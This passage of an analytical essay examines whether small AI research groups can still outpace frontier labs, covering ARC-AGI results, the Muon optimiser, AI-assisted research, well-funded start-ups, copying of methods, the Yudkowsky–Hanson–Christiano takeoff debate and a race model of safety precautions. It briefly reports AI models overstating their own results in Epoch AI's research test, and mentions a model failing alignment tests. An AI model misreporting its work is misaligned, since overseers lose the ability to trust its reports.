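The small models' lead didn't last. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of the year, and 54% with software from the start-up Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers. *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, an online book, reports scores of 70–80% for later frontier models. The small models also needed more computation than their parameter counts implied. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that they run the same layers many times, on many altered copies of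 each puzzle.

### Which ideas the large companies took up

There is no clear sign that a frontier lab adopted HRM or TRM, and Chollet and colleagues don't report that any did. They see similar cycles of checking and revision in commercial reasoning models, but the resemblance is poor evidence of borrowing because OpenAI released o1 nine months before the HRM paper. Frontier labs publish little about their designs, so one could be using the idea privately.

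University researchers responded more visibly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites around ten later papers on models of this type. Some effort therefore moved towards the approach, but too little to affect mainstream research much.

The ARC-AGI benchmark influenced the companies more than the small models did. Six months after launching its $1 million contest, ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI, and had heard from several large corporate laboratories with new internal projects (ARC Prize, 2024). Four frontier labs reported their scores on the benchmark in 2025. A small organisation had redirected some of the companies' effort by choosing a problem, without persuading them to use any particular method.

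Muon is a better example of a method that spread. It is an optimiser, the rule that turns the calculated effects of a model's weights into changes to them. Ordinary optimisers can let a few directions of change dominate, but Muon makes the change to each block of weights about equally large in every direction. Keller Jordan and others developed it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that in October 2024 Muon cut the record time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. OpenAI then hired Jordan, and in 2025 Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

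Muon could spread quickly because a company could add it to an existing training program and test it cheaply without changing anything else. Adopting TRM would have required a company to replace its whole approach to get better results on grid puzzles. Small groups can still produce important components of AI systems, but the evidence that they can produce competing systems is much weaker.

### Do AI tools change the odds?

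In 2010 Goertzel wanted most of his $25 million to pay programmers. AI agents can now do much of that work, so the same design would cost far less to build and test. Such work can also require little equipment. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training program, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if it helps, and repeats this overnight on one graphics processor. It can run about 96 experiments in eight hours.

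The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) had a more striking success in November 2026, when it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing theory that had been open since about 2009. PSI had launched that September with $58 million, according to Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026), and The Innermost Loop's *Physical Superintelligence* puts its team at nearly 20 people.

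The conjecture concerns how often a computer must read its input to answer a yes-or-no question. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the argument. If a quantum computer reads the input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input's bits, of degree at most 2T. A bit's influence is the average squared change in that polynomial when the bit flips. For example, in

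0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while the influence of x₃ is only 0.01. The conjecture says that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of the polynomial's variance divided by its degree. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bits and estimate the quantum computer's answer without exponentially more reads, at least for most random inputs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that most experts had already doubted that such a quantum advantage existed.

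One PSI employee, David Turturean, built the research system, according to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026). The system completed a proof on the third day of its run. AI models also drafted the paper and wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. Lean accepted that version.

A very small team can therefore settle a famous problem, but PSI's system ran on a non-public model from Anthropic. Nobody has published a comparison showing how much the system added to what the model could do alone. Anthropic decides who may use its unreleased models, so PSI's advantage over other small teams depends partly on a large company's permission. The proof is also an advance in another field that was made with AI, so it gives researchers no reason to change how they build AI.

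AI models have done much worse at inventing new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to match a recent training method that humans had invented and the models hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method wasn't new to them.

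*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from a test that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents lacked creativity and judgement, for example about when to drop a failing approach and start again.

The difference may come partly from how easy the answers are to check. Lean can reject a faulty proof without human help, so a system can make many attempts. Testing a training method means training models, which is expensive, and a small test can mislead if the method's benefit depends on scale. These limits may not last long. The best score on PostTrainBench, which asks agents to improve another model through further training, rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026).

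In both tests the agents worked alone. A small group could supply the judgement itself and leave the programming to the agents, which should make it more productive. But the frontier labs have the same tools, often earlier, and far more chips to run experiments on. Benaich cites Anthropic's figures showing that Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI tools therefore probably make it easier for a small group to do work that would have been impressive a few years ago, but not necessarily to surprise the frontier labs.

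### Start-ups with a billion dollars and no product

Some investors are betting heavily that small teams can still make important discoveries. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025, has a couple of dozen staff and wants to train large models with less data. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion, or about $40 million per employee, in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, although it had no product or revenue. It had already raised $180 million that January.

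Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by late 2025. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), his argument for such companies is that new ideas drove progress from 2012 until about 2020, that companies then relied on scaling for roughly five years, and that ideas were about to matter most again. Sutskever has first-hand experience of both kinds of progress, from AlexNet and OpenAI, but he also has billions of dollars staked on the prediction.

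Rojas cites a count of 29 research start-ups founded since June 2024 that had raised $23 billion in total, an average of nearly $800 million each. Fewer than 35% of the start-ups studied had anything to sell. Thinking Machines Lab is an exception, with annualized revenue of more than $100 million by September 2026.

These companies have small staffs and are formally independent, but they are well funded, so they only partly fit the definition of a small independent group. They can test ideas at scale much more freely than a university team can. Even so, $1 billion would cover less than half of one frontier training run if costs have kept rising at the earlier rate. Flapping Airplanes therefore needs its efficiency research to work before it can compete on equal terms.

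Goertzel had expected the demonstration to come before the funding, but these founders raised money based on a technical idea and their reputations, often from earlier work at a leading AI company. Their funding shows that investors think a small team could make a major advance, but not that one has. Safe Superintelligence has published no research since it began in 2024.

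## If a small group succeeded now, where would the money go?

Suppose a group of 20 people finds a way to train language models with a tenth of the usual computation. It publishes a paper and a small open-weight model, and other researchers confirm the result within a month. Companies, investors and governments would have reasons to respond, but several of their likely responses would bring the group little or no money.

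### Paying the group

A large company might buy the group for its members' skill, as Google did with Hinton's company. Investors have since given hundreds of millions of dollars to start-ups with no product, and would probably compete to fund a group with a confirmed result. A government grant would take longer and most likely come from the group's own country.

An impressive demonstration doesn't guarantee any of this. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson discusses Doug Engelbart, whose team showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, linked documents and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart's ideas shaped the next half-century of computing, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Several of its engineers went to Xerox, which developed the ideas further. Engelbart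 had no start-up investors competing to fund him, so a similar team would probably do better in 2026, but it might still end up working for a larger company.

### Copying the method

A frontier lab could use a published method without hiring anyone. Its engineers could implement the method from the paper, using coding agents to write much of the code. They would then train models of several sizes with and without the method to see whether the benefit grew or shrank with scale. If the benefit held up at larger sizes, they would add the method to the next large training run. The tests could take a few weeks for a method that changes only one part of the training program, as Muon did. A finished product would take longer because the large run can last months.

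This absorption would wipe out the group's advantage. The calculation is

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency of the method

If a small group has a thousandth as many chips as a frontier lab, a method ten times as efficient gives it a hundredth of the lab's effective compute. Its share falls back to a thousandth once the lab copies the method.

The strongest argument for this outcome is that the idea would reach more people sooner, because the lab already has the chips, customers and safety staff that the group would need years to acquire. Money would go to the method but not to its inventors. This would be a milder displacement than in nanotechnology, where both the inventors and their approach lost out.

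Secrecy can slow copying. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1, and about four months passed before DeepSeek released a comparable model with a published method. A small group could also sell access to its model without describing the training. Rivals could learn from the model's answers, but they couldn't use them to work out how the group had made training cheap. Funders, however, would have less reason to believe the group's claim of cheap training. The group would also have to keep its staff, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

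Patents offer less protection. Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that leaks help competitors copy whoever is ahead, and several competitors can use the same good design unless a patent prevents it. But patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, American courts often reject patents on abstract algorithms, and an outsider can't easily tell which algorithm a company runs in its own data centre. Google patented the transformer, but its rivals still built their businesses on it. Even a patent that holds up in court may not last if a government badly wants the technology. The Wrights won their case against Curtiss in 1914, but when the United States entered the First World War three years later, the government pressed aircraft makers to pool their patents.

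Companies would have the most trouble absorbing methods that don't suit existing chips. Graphics processors are fast when they do the same calculation on large blocks of numbers. Suppose ordinary training uses 40% of a chip's maximum speed, and a new method needs only a tenth of the arithmetic but runs at 5% of that speed. The new method would still take 80% as long, so a company would have little reason to switch. OpenCog may have this problem. Goertzel and Pitt describe its store of knowledge as a weighted hypergraph, a network in which one link can join many items, and graphics processors are inefficient at following such links through memory. A group with such a method might keep its lead for years, but it would have to pay for new hardware or accept a much smaller advantage.

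### Could a small project get too far ahead to copy?

Copying an advance also takes time, and some people expect one so large that competitors would have no time to copy it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes recalls that a decade or two ago people commonly discussed a small team whose system goes very quickly from unimpressive to far beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the best-known advocate of this view. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" and imagined a team much like the small AGI projects of the day. The team would combine published work with a few deep insights of its own and build an AI that could improve its own program.

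Yudkowsky guessed, partly from biology, that researchers needed about ten more major insights. The human body takes only about 30,000 genes, and a chimpanzee's brain has almost exactly the same areas as a human one, so a fairly small change in design seems to have produced a huge change in ability. Hanson replied that a mind is more like a city, which gets its power from everything in it rather than from a clever street plan. He thought useful tools required thousands of small insights from a large community, and that other people would copy the big ones. Industry, for example, began in a few places, but those places needed trading partners and never left everyone else behind. Hanson still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad that somebody was working on it.

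Paul Christiano made a different argument, based on investment, in a 2018 essay and a 2021 written discussion with Yudkowsky. He reasoned that before anyone can build an AI that transforms the world, somebody can build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. If a project could raise a certain sum to build the transformative AI, half that sum would have been a good investment in the slightly worse one six months earlier. Investors therefore fund promising work early. By the time a decisive system is possible, large companies have already spent heavily and found the easy improvements, so a small project is unlikely to take a sudden lead. Christiano expects bigger jumps in neglected areas. He attributed much of AlphaGo's leap to DeepMind putting a large team on a problem that had attracted little investment.

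Yudkowsky answered that some technologies have thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. An AI that improves itself might have a similar threshold, and its predecessor might look unimpressive until then. A valuable predecessor might also earn little, since regulation could keep it off the market. He also pointed out that no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas had done a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin.

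The record since then is mixed. In 2021, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 4%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast. But the systems that did so came from two large organisations, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which fits Christiano's view of who makes such advances. Christiano had also expected yearly investment in AI to grow from tens of billions of dollars into the trillions, which Yudkowsky said his own view practically ruled out. Investment has since risen a long way towards that level.

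Yudkowsky may have been right that a few ideas matter most. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed past gains in efficiency and attributed most of them to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. But neither gave its inventors a lasting lead, because they published their work and everyone else copied it. Yudkowsky also argued in 2011 that AI projects shared so little code that a team lost almost nothing by working alone. That is no longer true of most small teams, which start with other people's software and open weights.

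For these reasons, a sudden and decisive lead by a small project seems unlikely, but we can't tell from earlier advances what would happen beyond a threshold that no AI has crossed. If Yudkowsky's scenario did happen, there would be hardly any funding response to predict, because the project would have little need for more money by the time anyone noticed it.

### Buying more of the same

A successful new method could also increase spending on data centres for the existing approach. Governments mostly reacted to DeepSeek this way. That can be sensible, especially if the new method works better at larger scales.

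Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together that is up to $740 billion, or about $84 million an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts the same four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion. The table shows how long they would take, at $740 billion a year, to spend as much as some public programmes and as much as Goertzel wanted in 2010.

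| Programme | Total | Time for the four companies to spend it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goertzel's AGI toddler | $25 million | 18 minutes |
| NSF's award for open models | $75 million | 53 minutes |
| Britain's SOFAIR and BOLD laboratories | Up to £60 million | About 1 hour |
| NSF's X-Labs | $1.5 billion | 18 hours |
| The Genesis Mission | $5 billion | 2½ days |
| The EU's planned gigafactories | €20 billion | About 11 days |

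The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because the companies' capital spending pays for buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses, rather than scientists. It still shows that no grant of this size could change the overall direction of AI spending. Much of the companies' future spending is also hard to redirect. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that the commitments of these four companies and Oracle include leases of up to 30 years.

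A method that cut the need for chips could still reduce spending. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. Their shareholders might prefer the savings to larger models. If training took a tenth as many chips and companies did only five times as much of it, they would need half as many chips for training. But Nvidia's investors feared a similar drop in demand after R1, and the four companies' spending rose by about 80% between 2025 and 2026.

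A government grant could still direct research toward work that companies ignore or that a small group can't afford. For about $6 million, roughly the cost of V3's final training run, a government could test an outsider's method at a size that would interest a frontier lab, or pay for tests at several smaller sizes to see whether the benefit grew with size. Google could easily afford either, but the group might never have spent that much. Grants could also support methods that need unusual chips. Companies have less reason to try these methods while they are filling data centres with ordinary chips. Britain and the United States have programmes that could do some of this, though neither guarantees a large-scale test to every small group with a promising result.

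### Rules instead of grants

Officials might also see the group's result mainly as a danger. If 20 people could train a powerful model with a tenth of the computation, so could criminals or a hostile state. The government would then want to test the model, protect its weights from theft and perhaps restrict publication before it paid for more research. New rules can also move money without a grant, for example by making companies hire auditors or safety staff.

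Goertzel and Pitt considered only the most drastic rule, a ban on AGI research, and expected it to fail. Before an AGI Sputnik moment, they argued, officials couldn't tell dangerous research from ordinary useful software, and about a dozen AGI experts at a recent workshop had failed to agree on a test for doing so. Afterwards, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would continue even if others stopped, and development would outpace treaty negotiations. AGI research would also be easier to hide than a nuclear test. A ban that some countries ignored might be worse than none, because it would push the work towards countries that cared less about safety. The only exception they allowed was a false alarm, in which progress stalled after the Sputnik moment and gave diplomats time to catch up.

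They wanted research on AGI and research on its ethics to advance together, rather than finishing the ethics research before anyone built AGI. They wanted both to begin early, while slow computers still limited how fast AGI could develop. They also expected more money for ethics once AGI research had produced exciting results. That has partly happened, since Britain now funds a safety institute that didn't exist in 2012. But the four companies would spend that institute's 2025/26 budget in about an hour.

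As Goertzel and Pitt predicted, no major government had banned AGI research by early December 2026, but several intermediate measures were under discussion. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps carry out voluntary commitments the six companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

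Members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models did unintended harm to others. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

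Such rules could exempt a small group or burden it. A law that defined advanced models by the computation used to train them might not cover an unusually efficient model. If the law covered the model because of its capabilities, a group of 20 people might struggle to pay for compliance or liability insurance. That would give the group another reason to sell to a large company, so a rule meant to restrain large companies could help one of them acquire the method.

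Goertzel and Pitt were right that it's hard to say where regulation should begin. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, December 2026).

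Their claim that nobody could monitor AGI development looks weaker for now, because frontier training needs data centres that are hard to hide. In November, for instance, Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia. But if a small group made frontier training possible on a few hundred chips, developers would no longer need such conspicuous sites. The kind of breakthrough Goertzel hoped for would therefore strengthen his old argument against a ban.

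### How a race can reduce caution

A breakthrough could also make other developers less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Its main assumptions are:

- Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
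- The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. Suppose first that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting precautions slightly gives a team a better chance of winning, but it also makes disaster likelier if the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

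s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With μ = 2, full enmity (e = 1) and five teams, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Putting other values into the paper's formulas, still with μ = 2, gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
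| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

These numbers illustrate the model and aren't forecasts. Enmity always increases the danger, and extra competitors usually do. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses precautions equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and the lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%.

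A striking result from a small group would change several of these conditions. It would add a competitor and show everyone what was possible. If every company then copied the method, the differences between them might shrink. An AGI Sputnik moment that also increased rivalry between countries would make the problem worse. According to this model, the publicity that Goertzel wanted to attract funding could reduce the care that he and Pitt wanted developers to take.

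The model simplifies heavily by assuming one race with one winner, where precautions only slow a team down and nobody enforces any rules. Real companies sell many products and can lose customers if their models misbehave. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), although its rivals were releasing models at the time. OpenAI released a successor in November, so the cancellation may show only that a company will accept a short delay.

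The commitments of late 2026 could help teams agree to move away from the equilibrium together, an approach Armstrong and colleagues briefly suggest. If every team increases its precautions by the same amount, the same team still wins and a disaster becomes less likely. Outside auditors matter because each team would still gain by cheating. The effect of sharing information is harder to judge. Competitors would learn from published perplexity figures how close they were, which can increase the danger in the model, but the companies can't enforce a limit on capability without measuring it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

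A small group that hadn't signed the voluntary commitments would be a weak point, because they wouldn't bind it. Suppose the six companies all keep complete precautions, and an outside team's capability is 0.4 below the leader's. The outsider can win by setting its precautions just under 0.6, with a roughly 40% chance of disaster. It would gain by doing so if its enmity were above 0.4. The proposed laws might bind such a group, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a frontier lab could copy a good method in weeks.
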